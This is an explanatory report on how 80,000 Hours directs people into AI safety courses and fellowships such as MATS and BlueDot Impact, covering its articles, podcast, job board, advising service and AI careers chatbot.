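# 80,000 Hours as a route into AI safety fellowships and courses

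## What 80,000 Hours and the AI safety training programmes do

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free careers advice to people who want to do good through their work. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Since 2016 it has ranked risks from artificial intelligence (AI) as the world's most pressing problem. Much of its work is now steering people towards AI safety, which is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

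People who take this advice often can't go straight into a job, because they lack the background and nobody in the field knows their work. Training programmes try to help with both problems. Courses are short, usually part-time programmes of reading and group discussion. Fellowships are selective, usually paid and full-time, and give each person a mentor for some months. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), which runs a fellowship, had taken 446 people by the start of 2026.

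Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary a little, and 80,000 Hours sometimes uses a stricter one that requires AI to do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

### 80,000 Hours

Ben Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill started 80,000 Hours in 2011, though accounts disagree on the month. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* describes a soft launch in February under the name High Impact Careers. Another EA Forum page gives July, and MacAskill gives October on his website. These dates probably mark different stages of a gradual start.

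That summer MacAskill and others wanted to bring 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, into one legal organisation so that both could hire paid staff. Seventeen people voted on a name for the new organisation and picked "Centre for Effective Altruism". They hadn't intended the name for public use, but "effective altruism" caught on as the name of the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to.

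80,000 Hours is named after its estimate of the length of an average career, based on working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It was founded on the idea that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, but ordinary careers advice rarely compares them on this.

In its early years, 80,000 Hours emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in finance or technology and donating much of the salary. From about 2015 it shifted towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy. According to EA Forum, the wider movement changed its mind partly because billionaire donors had arrived, which made money seem plentiful and skilled people scarce. This was especially true of AI safety, which had fairly small funding gaps and needed deep technical expertise. The shift also made training more important, because would-be AI safety researchers in 2015 had no equivalent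 of the recruitment schemes through which someone earning to give can join a bank.

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. AI ranks highly in large part because it is neglected. The organisation estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on the most severe AI risks in 2022, and 80,000 Hours (2026) still put the number at only a few thousand, compared with millions working on conventional social issues. In 2025, the organisation, which already ranked AI first, decided to put almost all its new effort into AI.

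For most of its history, 80,000 Hours was legally a project of Effective Ventures, a pair of linked British and American entities that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, as 80,000 Hours' *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* explains. The whole group was disrupted in late 2022 by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of effective altruism projects. 80,000 Hours' chief executive left to run Effective Ventures' British arm on an interim basis and did not return. Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024, a month after 80,000 Hours announced it would leave Effective Ventures.

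80,000 Hours completed the exit on 1 April 2025. 80,000 Hours (2025) describes two new British bodies. 80,000 Hours Limited, a not-for-profit company limited by guarantee, runs the services and employs the staff. 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. Each has its own board, and one person sits on both. The new structure is legally separate but kept personal ties to other EA organisations. The company's first directors included the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former 80,000 Hours advising manager who had moved to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA and AI safety work.

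80,000 Hours has grown quickly. It reports spending about $3.2 million in 2020, with the equivalent of 15 full-time staff and contractors, and $10.4 million in 2024, with 37. By early 2026 it had 50 primary staff, a slightly different measure. Its *Half-year update* lists 15 of them in operations, 12 in careers services and 7 on the podcast. Around 20 more people joined in the first half of 2026, and that autumn 80,000 Hours wrote in an advertisement for a lawyer that it had "nearly doubled in size since mid-2025". If it grew from the 35 staff mentioned in an earlier hiring notice, the total is now somewhere in the sixties.

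80,000 Hours publishes a website, a careers guide, a podcast and videos. It also runs a job board and an AI careers chatbot, advises people one-on-one, and headhunts by drawing up lists of candidates for hiring managers. Its intended audience is English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45.

### MATS and other fellowships

MATS is a nonprofit that runs a fellowship resembling a short research apprenticeship. Applicants fill in a form, which takes an hour or two. Those who advance take coding or work tests and have interviews. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks working full-time on a research project with one or more mentors from places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

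According to MATS's *Winter 2026* page, fellows choose a research direction with their mentor and work more independently as the programme goes on. The programme also includes workshops, talks and office hours, and each fellow has a research manager. About two weeks after the main programme ends, fellows who have shown strong promise can start a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, either continuing the same research or pursuing something that grew out of it. By MATS's count, about three quarters of fellows continue, so most spend closer to a year than 12 weeks in the programme.

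Some participants work in areas other than machine learning. For Autumn 2026, MATS ran seven tracks, including theory, policy and governance, systems security and biosecurity, plus one for people who want to found organisations or build up the field.

The most recent MATS call for applications, for a cohort running from 19 January to 10 April 2027, closed on 6 September 2026. MATS offered a stipend of $6,400 a month, or $19,200 over the twelve weeks, along with housing, meals and travel. Fellows also get a budget for compute, the processing power that experiments on AI models need, of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on the others. In Summer 2026 MATS offered a stipend of $15,000 for the same length of time, and the ten-week Autumn cohort got $5,000 a month, so the new monthly rate is 28% higher.

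MATS's cohorts have also grown. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of MATS's programme page. Those 120 fellows equal more than a quarter of everyone MATS took in its first four years, and MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three.

MATS reports that 75% of its fellows from before 2026 now work in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), transparency and security. Its earlier figure, worded slightly differently, was about 80%, and around a tenth of alumni had helped to found a start-up in the field. These numbers are impressive for any training scheme, but they are MATS's own, and a programme this selective will admit plenty of people who were already heading into the field.

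80,000 Hours is particularly excited about two fellowships, MATS and the Horizon Fellowship. Horizon places people with expertise in AI and other emerging technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Fellows do a policy job instead of a research project, and the programme suits people who want to work on policy from inside government.

AI companies also run fellowships. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's scheme, describes four months of research under the company's researchers, at $3,850 a week in the United States. That is more than twice the MATS stipend, though MATS also pays for housing and food. In Britain, ERA runs an AI fellowship in Cambridge and LASR Labs runs a research programme in London. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists both.

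### BlueDot Impact's courses

A BlueDot course requires far less of participants. BlueDot's team had previously run courses on AGI safety (AGI Safety Fundamentals) and alternative proteins, and BlueDot Impact began as a separate organisation so that they could concentrate on courses. It no longer lists the alternative proteins course. Most people now begin with AGI Strategy, an introduction to where AI is heading and what might make it go well, and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity.

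BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course, for example, takes 30 hours, which participants can complete over six weeks or six days with the same content. Each unit has two to three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call in which about eight participants discuss the material with an AI safety expert. The syllabus covers the main open problems, such as interpretability (working out what is going on inside a model) and AI control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it has bad aims). Applicants need a basic understanding of how developers train large language models, and those without it can take a two-hour online primer.

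The course is free. Taking AGI Strategy first and then this course requires 55 to 70 hours in total, less than two working weeks.

BlueDot staff also look out for promising participants during the course and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. Grants are available after the course, from small sums for a project up to $200,000 for someone leaving a job to move into the field.

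BlueDot Impact's claims about results need more care than those of MATS. It advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. Elsewhere it says it has trained more than 10,000 people and that "100s" now work on making AI go well. That seems much lower than 25%, which would be 2,500 people. The figures may still be consistent if many of those who start don't graduate, if an impactful role need not be in AI, or if the 25% describes only recent courses, but they should not be used interchangeably.

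### The usual order, and how people depart from it

In theory, someone following this route reads an 80,000 Hours article or hears the podcast, takes a course to learn the basics, wins a place on a fellowship, and gets a job because of the research they did there. The organisations plan around something like this route. BlueDot presents its technical course as preparation for MATS, the Anthropic scheme and half a dozen other fellowships, and its alumni have gone on to all of them.

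Many people skip steps. BlueDot recommends AGI Strategy before the technical course but doesn't require it. MATS looks for strong reasoning and research potential, which an applicant may have developed in a doctorate just as well as in a reading group. An experienced security engineer or civil servant might need neither programme and can apply for jobs directly from the job board.

Time constraints push people in the same direction. In a guide to entering AI safety in three months, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours suggests a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, then working out one's comparative advantages, testing one's fit, doing side projects, meeting people and applying for things. The full sequence can't fit into three months. A part-time course takes six weeks and a fellowship ten or twelve, and someone who applied to MATS at the September 2026 deadline would wait four and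 a half months for it to begin. A three-month pivot therefore more or less has to leave out the fellowship.

The guide's evidence is also weaker than it may look. Its author reports that almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps, but this doesn't show how many others followed them without finding such work.

80,000 Hours and the training programmes are also linked to each other. 80,000 Hours' job board has a page that collects courses and fellowships, and BlueDot lists 80,000 Hours among the places where its alumni work. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours' headhunting team was hiring somebody to widen its database of candidates, partly through partnerships with fellowships (De Santis, *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has made grants to MATS and BlueDot. It also gave over £20 million of the roughly £45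 million that 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* page.

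## How the articles and podcast send people to training programmes

80,000 Hours relies mostly on two kinds of article. A problem profile explains why an issue matters, including how few people work on it, and gives the best arguments that the worry is mistaken. A career review explains how to work on the issue by describing what the job is like, who tends to be good at it and what to do first. 80,000 Hours has problem profiles on power-seeking AI systems, catastrophic misuse of AI, AI-enabled power grabs, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do.

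A reader convinced by a profile can go on to a review. The reviews mention courses and fellowships and also point to job listings and free one-on-one advice, so applying to a training programme is only one of several things a reader might do next.

### A software engineer reads the technical review

The summary at the top of 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that strong software engineers can apply for some research jobs right now, even without a machine learning background. So its first advice to an engineer with some years in industry but little knowledge of machine learning is that training may be unnecessary.

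The engineer then has to choose a kind of work. Empirical researchers run experiments on current AI systems, while theoretical researchers use mathematics and argument to study how future systems might behave. In both, research leads set the direction and contributors do the research. An engineer fits most naturally as an empirical contributor, a role that involves a lot of programming and often doesn't require a PhD.

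Two employers provide tests of fit. Google DeepMind's safety team would probably interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who, with a few weeks' work, could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Anyone near this standard can start applying.

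These tests seem to date from 2023 or earlier. In 2026, 80,000 Hours' co-founder Ben Todd pointed out that AI is now very good at programming tasks that last several hours. Passing the tests therefore probably shows less about an applicant than it used to.

An engineer who doesn't yet meet the requirements can follow a study plan that covers calculus and linear algebra, then neural networks through online videos and courses, then building a small network in PyTorch, a common software package for neural networks. 80,000 Hours warns readers to find out how much a particular job requires before they spend hundreds of hours studying.

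The training programmes first appear at this point. For learning about AI safety as a subject, 80,000 Hours suggests the AI Alignment course from AGI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's forerunner. It also suggests Intro to ML Safety, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and the curriculum of ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), which teaches the engineering needed for empirical safety research.

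For practice, the engineer can replicate published papers and post the code online, ideally getting feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than 100 hours. Another option is a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, which 80,000 Hours thinks is probably very challenging without a mentor. ARENA uses this curriculum, so it may suit people who would struggle alone. (The review's writer discloses in a footnote that Hilton is their brother.)

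MATS gets only one sentence, about what its mentors work on, which is surprisingly little given how enthusiastic 80,000 Hours is about it elsewhere. The engineer would learn that MATS exists, but not who should apply or when. Athena, a mentorship programme for women with technical backgrounds who want alignment jobs, also gets one sentence.

The fellowships are easier to find in 80,000 Hours' *Technical AI safety upskilling resources*, a list of what its advisers often share with people who have relevant skills but need concrete ideas. Its fellowships section has nine entries, including MATS, Anthropic's scheme, LASR Labs, ERA and ARENA. The entries are links with no guidance on length or difficulty, so readers still have to visit each programme's website to compare them.

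At this point the engineer can apply for a fellowship, a job or both. 80,000 Hours encourages people to apply before they feel fully prepared, because they will learn so much at work. It thinks the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job as one, probably at a leading AI company. This advice is awkward for somebody who worries about AI because, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, such jobs could do harm by making AI systems more capable.

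It also warns that jobs are competitive, partly because the field is short of managers, and that most are in a few places such as the San Francisco Bay Area and London. It adds that researchers disagree so strongly about methods that some will think any given project is useless or even dangerous.

80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* recommends more than 20 careers and labels six of them a "key bottleneck", including grantmaking, technical governance and AI safety fieldbuilding (getting more people to work on AI safety). Technical research doesn't have the label, which may be because of the shortage of managers, since more applicants won't help much if nobody has time to manage them. 80,000 Hours still thinks technical research may be the best thing a well-suited person can do.

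### Courses and fellowships for governance and policy

80,000 Hours is more enthusiastic about training programmes in its governance reviews. *AI policy and strategy research* calls fellowships "among the best ways to enter policy work" because they provide experience, funding, mentoring and contacts all at once. Its examples include the Horizon Fellowship, the TechCongress Fellowship and a science and technology fellowship run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Many policy fellowships require an advanced degree, though some accept college graduates.

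In the same review, 80,000 Hours suggests that people deciding when to apply test themselves by writing about AI policy and asking for feedback. If they get no encouragement after a month or so and don't feel they are progressing, it advises them not to put much more time into working alone, since they might do better with the mentors and colleagues of a fellowship or graduate programme. Someone who can only be productive in a close team probably shouldn't become a researcher.

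80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* is for people with quantitative backgrounds who could help write or enforce rules on AI, for example by testing models or working out how to define a restricted chip. Our software engineer might do better in this field than in research. Policy organisations are so short of technical people that even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington. The drawbacks are lower pay, less job security and, in some roles, more time spent explaining technology than building it. 80,000 Hours recommends fellowships and internships especially to people moving into governance from technical work.

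80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* has more severe caveats. Most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. Many are partisan, so a past donation to one party can rule out jobs with the other. A badly designed policy is also much harder to reverse than a mistaken report. Fellowships are again among the best ways in, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior role takes so long.

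All three reviews include BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course among their top recommendations for people who are seriously considering this work. BlueDot says the course takes around 40 hours over six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion. Participants can finish in six full days or spread it out around a job. They don't need to have taken another BlueDot course, but some familiarity with AI helps.

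For fellowships, 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in AI policy?* is more practical than its technical counterpart, because it includes places and lengths. These are some of its entries:

| Fellowship | Where | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR and Future Impact Group | Worldwide | Part-time |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Washington or remote | Full-time during the summer |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | US or UK | Three months, full-time |
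| RAND (a policy research organisation) | US or UK | A year or more, full-time |
| Horizon and TechCongress | Washington | A year or more, full-time |
| Talos Network | Europe | Full-time |

MATS and another fellowship, Astra, also have policy streams lasting three months or more. The Institute for Law and AI runs a fellowship for lawyers and law students. Someone who can't leave a job could start with SPAR or Future Impact Group, whereas Horizon requires moving to Washington.

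### How the advice has changed

80,000 Hours' older technical advice was mostly about degrees and self-study. The site's *Topic archive* includes a 2016 reading syllabus, a 2017 review of machine learning PhDs and a 2018 guide for engineers on entering the field. *AI safety researcher career review*, an earlier and shorter technical review, also discussed PhDs for researchers, and master's degrees or industry training for engineers. Its top recommendation for readers who already knew the field was a step-by-step guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith.

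The current review is largely based on that guide. It still treats a PhD as practically the default for research leads, but gives engineers several ways to do without one. It also still cites 80,000 Hours' 2022 estimate of about 300 technical researchers. The newer fellowships mostly appear in a separate resource list. 80,000 Hours seems to have updated its technical recommendations largely by adding that list, so a reader who stops at the review will get a somewhat dated picture.

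80,000 Hours has rebuilt its governance advice more thoroughly. In *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, Todd (2021) introduced the policy review and described the task in broad terms, such as sharing the benefits of AI widely and avoiding military competition. A condensed later version, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, came after ChatGPT had made regulation a subject of active debate. By 2026, the organisation was splitting its general governance review into separate guides for research, technical governance and government work. Readers now get caveats that fit the job they are considering, so researchers elsewhere need not read about a federal agency's citizenship rules, which are irrelevant to many of them.

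### What the podcast adds

The 80,000 Hours Podcast consists mainly of long interviews with experts, with 45 interviews in 2024. People often first hear about AI safety through podcasts and similar projects, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. Someone who would never search for a career review may still listen to a conversation about whether AI will take their job.

An interviewer can also put listeners' doubts to the guest. In 80,000 Hours' transcript of its May 2026 episode with Todd, the host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asks what he would tell people who want to do good but don't think they suit an AI job or can't change careers now. Todd suggests donating, spreading accurate ideas about AI or helping build political support for regulating its pace. That question would be out of place in a career review, which is written for people already considering the career.

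Listeners can also hear how a guest came to a view. Todd describes being shocked in February 2026 when forecasters he respected put the chance that AI research automation would begin that year at about 10%. Hearing his account may persuade people more than reading the same number in an article, although it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right.

Some episodes are about entering the field. In March 2018, Jan Leike explained how to become an alignment researcher like him, and in a later episode machine learning engineers discussed whether to do a PhD or go straight into programming. 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025) collects advice from 16 former guests, including the AI researcher Chris Olah on the value of unusual combinations of skills.

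Todd's episode has the most direct link to training programmes. His plan for moving into AI risk within months, as summarised on the EA Forum, follows much the same steps as the former adviser's three-month guide. Listeners begin with 80,000 Hours' 11 essential readings on AI and a BlueDot course. They then ask people at target organisations how to become the best candidate within three months and apply broadly, including to the growing number of fellowships on the job board.

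Todd thinks people can get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. 80,000 Hours has usually been more cautious. In an introduction to its career paths, it warned that most are hard to enter and that people often spend years building skills first. In the technical review, it suggests that preparation could take several years, though exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have sometimes made the move in less than a year.

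These claims are compatible if Todd means people who already have useful skills, such as an experienced manager who needs to learn about AI. They're harder to reconcile for a beginner who wants to do research. Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the shortest timeline, and he distinguishes between a new graduate and a senior official who already has influence. He was also promoting a new book on careers, so he had a reason to make the change sound achievable.

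### Visits, hours and applications

80,000 Hours estimates that listening to its podcast nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, from 128,881 hours to 374,880. The latest growth came from video, with total hours rising 22% in 2024 while listening on audio platforms such as Spotify stayed mostly flat. The podcast team adopted a video-first strategy late that year. By June 2025, YouTube accounted for 64% of listening and watching time, up from 20% in 2024, and the annualised total had reached 560,000 hours. The team has since hired more hosts and started experimenting with explainers presented directly to camera.

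80,000 Hours is cautious about this growth because it suspects YouTube viewers may be less engaged than its other listeners. An hour of video might therefore lead to fewer applications than an hour of audio.

The website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, and visitors spent 157,239 hours reading it. That is about 86 seconds per visit, down from 113 seconds in 2020, because visits nearly doubled over those four years while reading time rose by only 45%. The technical review would take well over half an hour to read, so most visitors can't have read close to all of it, though a minority will have stayed much longer than the average. Visits fell in 2025, which 80,000 Hours attributes to cutting back on marketing to attract newsletter subscribers.

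These figures don't measure applications. They cover every subject on the site and podcast, not just AI, and a hundred hours of listening could come from one devoted listener or from a hundred people who each tried a single episode. Some of those listeners will already work in AI safety. Reach also hasn't always led to the results 80,000 Hours was after. It found that its paid advertising, which generally met expectations, wasn't attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted.

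Total listening time is also a poor measure of how many people the podcast sends to training programmes. If all 120 fellows in MATS's summer 2026 cohort had listened to 20 hours of the podcast before applying, their listening would come to 2,400 hours, about 0.6% of the 2024 total. Total listening could therefore rise or fall substantially without a matching change in applications or fellows. Finding out how many people the podcast sends to MATS or BlueDot requires asking the applicants.

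## How the job board, advising and headhunting match people to places

80,000 Hours has a careers services team that tries to match particular people to particular places, while its articles and podcast episodes give everyone the same advice. The team runs the job board, which anyone can search, and one-on-one advising, which people have to apply for. It also headhunts for employers who want a list of candidates. In a hiring post from May 2026, Koehler says the team aims to help more people land high-impact roles.

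### What gets onto the job board

80,000 Hours published 5,498 vacancies on its job board in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and about 22 for every working day. Conor Barnes manages the board. He and his colleagues regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, and they take suggestions from experts, other staff and the public. According to 80,000 Hours, they normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy when they already know the organisation and the type of role. They spend longer on unfamiliar ones and sometimes ask an outside expert. Much of the judgement therefore happens earlier, when somebody decides which organisations to check.

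A listing means 80,000 Hours thinks the role may be among the best opportunities for some of its readers. The organisation asks people not to infer anything from a role's absence. The team is likely to miss roles at new organisations, roles outside the US and UK, and good jobs at employers with too many vacancies to review.

A role can qualify for 80,000 Hours' job board because it helps solve a major problem directly or because it builds career capital (the skills, experience, knowledge, connections and credentials that help someone do so later). Courses and fellowships mostly fall into the second group. They would be hard to find among thousands of jobs, so 80,000 Hours has built a collections page for them and for internships. It also highlights some roles, and visitors can filter for those. Another filter hides career development roles, so anyone looking for a fellowship should probably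 leave it off.

Visitors can sort listings by date, or by a score that combines the team's rating of a role with its age. One version adds one to the rating and divides the sum by the role's age in working days raised to the power of 1.8. Another uses a power of 1.1, which gives the rating more weight. At ten working days, the first version divides by about 63 and the second by about 13. A fellowship that takes applications for a month could fall far down the list before its deadline, although visitors can also sort by closing date. 80,000 Hours tested other ranking algorithms in late 2025 and found that the existing one worked best.

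### The higher bar for roles outside AI

After the 2025 decision to focus on AI, Barnes spent less time looking for roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He still added these roles but relied more on outside evaluators, accepting that he might miss less established organisations.

In July 2026 he stopped posting mid-career and senior roles in those three fields. He explains why in 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). AI had improved faster that year than he expected, and he thinks it quite plausible that AI will transform the world within five years. He believes experienced people would do much more good by working on that. The change doesn't affect roles in biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism or macrostrategy (research into the biggest questions about humanity's future).

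Junior roles in the three fields also stay, because they can teach habits that are useful in AI work. Global health and animal welfare charities in the EA movement, for example, care unusually strongly about calibration, or having the right amount of confidence in one's beliefs. Barnes admits that while the charities want someone to work on malaria or factory farming, he partly hopes that person will later leave for AI.

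He also grants that work outside AI is much more tractable, but thinks the urgency of AI outweighs this. To the objection that some people are better suited to other causes, he replies that fit usually depends on the type of role, since every field needs operations, strategy and communications. This argument is persuasive for an operations manager, but less so for an epidemiologist who has spent fifteen years on malaria. He isn't very worried about losing users, since 88% of those who had used the board since the 2025 change clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant roles. But the board already favoured such roles by then, so the figure partly reflects what users were shown.

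Barnes concedes that he could be wrong, and the board now links more prominently to alternatives. One of these is the EA Opportunities Board, which mostly listed internships, volunteering and part-time roles when the Centre for Effective Altruism took it over in early 2025. In April 2026 the Centre started adding full-time jobs with help from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, another careers organisation. Hasselblad (2026) reports in *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* that the EA Opportunities Board includes most of 80,000 Hours' full-time roles and that its monthly visitors have risen from about 1,500 to 7,900 since the start of 2025.

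*The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* credits most of its opportunities to 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, and lists courses as well as jobs, including a BlueDot course on the future of AI. In the Centre's research, 48% of visitors weren't using 80,000 Hours' board or any other popular one to find EA roles. 80,000 Hours' choices therefore reach people who never visit its site, and someone could find a fellowship because Barnes had chosen it without knowing that 80,000 Hours was involved.

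### The dispute over jobs at OpenAI

In the summer of 2024, EA Forum users argued about whether 80,000 Hours should advertise any jobs at OpenAI. Safety researchers had been leaving the company. Critics accused it of breaking a promise to give a safety team computing power, and of threatening to take back departing employees' equity unless they agreed never to criticise it.

Some critics were angry on behalf of job seekers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the discussion, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, thought it was irresponsible to send someone to OpenAI without warning them how it treated its employees. Others argued that readers would take a listing as an endorsement whatever the disclaimers said, because 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good.

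One critic doubted that the listings could help even if OpenAI's safety jobs were valuable. OpenAI is the most famous AI company, the critic argued, so anyone who learns of its vacancies only from 80,000 Hours probably won't contribute much to safety. The listings might instead sway people who already know about OpenAI but have doubts, by lending the company 80,000 Hours' good reputation.

Barnes agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise preventing an existential catastrophe, but he kept some of its jobs on the board. In his replies, in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, he says the board exists to show people where they can work on important problems or build career capital, and that a good role can exist at an organisation whose mission he disagrees with. He had already limited the OpenAI listings to information security and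 direct safety work, and was leaving out some jobs that mentioned safety in the description because he doubted they were really about safety.

Barnes increasingly decided which jobs qualified by looking at the team. He was happy to list a post in Alignment Science, for instance, because of how OpenAI described that team's work. Critics replied that a company that had broken its promises shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt about its job descriptions, and that 80,000 Hours should judge for itself whether OpenAI's "alignment" jobs were really alignment work. The critics have the stronger argument. Barnes said he would reconsider if a team's published research didn't match its description, which is a sensible test, but it can take a long time to give an answer, and by then the new employee has started work.

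The argument did change the listings. 80,000 Hours originally described OpenAI as a "leading" company and mentioned news stories about its safety work without saying what they were. By 5 July, the description stated that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions there and not necessarily others. A month later, "leading" had become "frontier", and the description included a link about concerns over OpenAI's HR practices.

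Barnes has since stated a broader policy of not posting jobs at frontier AI companies that advance what AI can do. This is a change from February 2024, when an 80,000 Hours writer said that even non-safety work at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. Barnes also rules out posting a harmful job in the hope that a well-meaning reader would do less damage in it than whoever else the company might hire, because he thinks that is too morally fraught to propose to a stranger.

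### Who gets a call with an adviser

The job board has no limit on users, but advisers can only talk to so many people. The application is short. Porteous, who runs the advising team, says it has just two substantive questions, about which problems the applicant finds most pressing and which careers they are considering. Demand has grown much faster than the number of calls:

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
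|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

The last column isn't quite an acceptance rate, since some people may have more than one call, but it roughly shows how much harder it has become to get a call. 80,000 Hours raised its bar for applicants, which cut calls by about 20%, and describes staffing as the main obstacle to growth. It has also begun approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon to offer them calls, so some of the people it most wants to advise don't have to compete with the 9,000 applicants.

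80,000 Hours' November 2025 application page, *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, says advisers are most helpful to analytical people who want to do the most good, are open to the possibility of rapid AI progress, and hope to work on one of the organisation's main problems, especially AI. Porteous says the team still talks to people interested in other top problems, including animal welfare, but sets a higher bar for them.

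In Hoskin's *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a question-and-answer thread from September 2023, advisers explained more fully why they turn some applicants away. Some are too early in their careers, such as first-year students, who would usually get more from the free career guide than from half an hour with an adviser. Others are already doing excellent work but aren't at a point where a call would help much. Sometimes the team makes a mistake. Hoskin was rejected for advising before she became an adviser, and she knows of other rejected applicants who went on to successful careers.

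People can apply again after six months. In the meantime, the advisers suggest spending an hour filling in the document used on the call, then sending it to someone trustworthy for comments. They think this gives people much of a call's value. It can't replace the introductions, which may matter most to someone who knows nobody in the field.

### What happens on the call

Before a call, the advisee fills in preparation material, which the adviser reads. The adviser begins the call by asking questions to fill in the gaps and build a rough picture of the person. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 advertisement for new advisers, lists what advisers have to work out during the conversation: the advisee's comparative advantage, whether the advisee has a realistic understanding of the problem, and which introduction or pushback would be most likely to change what the advisee does next.

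Advisers usually suggest next steps, such as things to read or ways to test a career, rather than a plan for the next decade. They might point someone who needs training to a course or fellowship, and introduce someone who is ready for work to a hiring manager. They can also answer questions by email later. The team has also made small grants when a little money would make a career move possible.

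In 2023, one adviser estimated that each advisee took about 2.25 hours of focused time, including preparation, notes and follow-up, and that a full-time adviser did around 400 calls a year. At the start of 2026, the team had four advisers, who planned about 300 calls between them for the first quarter, or about six a week each. New advisers are expected to do 10 to 12 a week, according to the job advertisement. 80,000 Hours was hoping to hire up to three people, so it could offer considerably more calls by the end of the year.

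Two hours isn't long for an adviser to understand somebody's life, and in the 2023 thread one person worried that advisers might push people into something unsuitable. They also worried that advisees would be afraid to disagree, because the same advisers introduce people to employers. A manager who had recently left the team replied that advisers relieve pressure more than they add to it. He had given detailed feedback on over 100 calls, which the team records with permission, and thought harmful advice was extremely rare. Colleagues who listen to the recordings should catch an adviser who is rude or wrong about the facts, but they are less likely to notice when an advisee is agreeing out of politeness.

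### What advisers tell people who keep getting rejected

Some advisees have already applied to many AI safety organisations without success. One person in the thread had applied to more than five fellowships, which they estimated had between 6 and 31 applicants per place, and asked what 80,000 Hours would say to people in that position.

Hoskin and her colleagues said a couple of rejections were too few to conclude much from. They suggested waiting for ten rejections without an interview, though they said the number was somewhat arbitrary. After that, they would discuss more study, a job in industry to build skills, or work on a different problem. Someone who has learned machine learning can use it to advise policymakers, move into information security, or earn a good salary and donate. One adviser added that not everyone should retrain in machine learning, giving the singer Shakira as an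 example.

They also said that people entering through academia or software engineering faced much less of a bottleneck than those relying on "EA fellowships", and that these ordinary routes were their top recommendations anyway. This is striking because 80,000 Hours now works closely with the fellowships. But the comparison applied to technical research in 2023, when there were fewer fellowships, and advisers may well say something different today.

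Barnes says people with great credentials still fail to get jobs, partly because the roles often require particular skills and a lot of context about AI safety, and partly because the field is short of managers. One commenter compared calling for more applicants in these conditions to advertising a restaurant's tacos all over the city and running out after 50 customers. The comparison seems fair for junior research jobs, but it applies less to people who could manage others, and the advising team now wants to reach more senior people and potential founders.

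### AdvisorBot

80,000 Hours launched a beta version of AdvisorBot, its AI careers adviser, in late 2025. At first it helped people prepare for calls and explore jobs within a new user portal, which also recommends roles and tracks applications. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* advised new users to start with the bot and apply for a human adviser if they wanted more in-depth advice. Anyone can make an account in about a minute, so people no longer need to pass a selection process to get personalised advice.

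The bot runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*, it can search the job board, give users a career quiz, remember what they say and email them about deadlines. The emails could be useful for fellowships, which open for a few weeks and then close for months. Someone who asks about MATS a week after the deadline could get a reminder before the next one.

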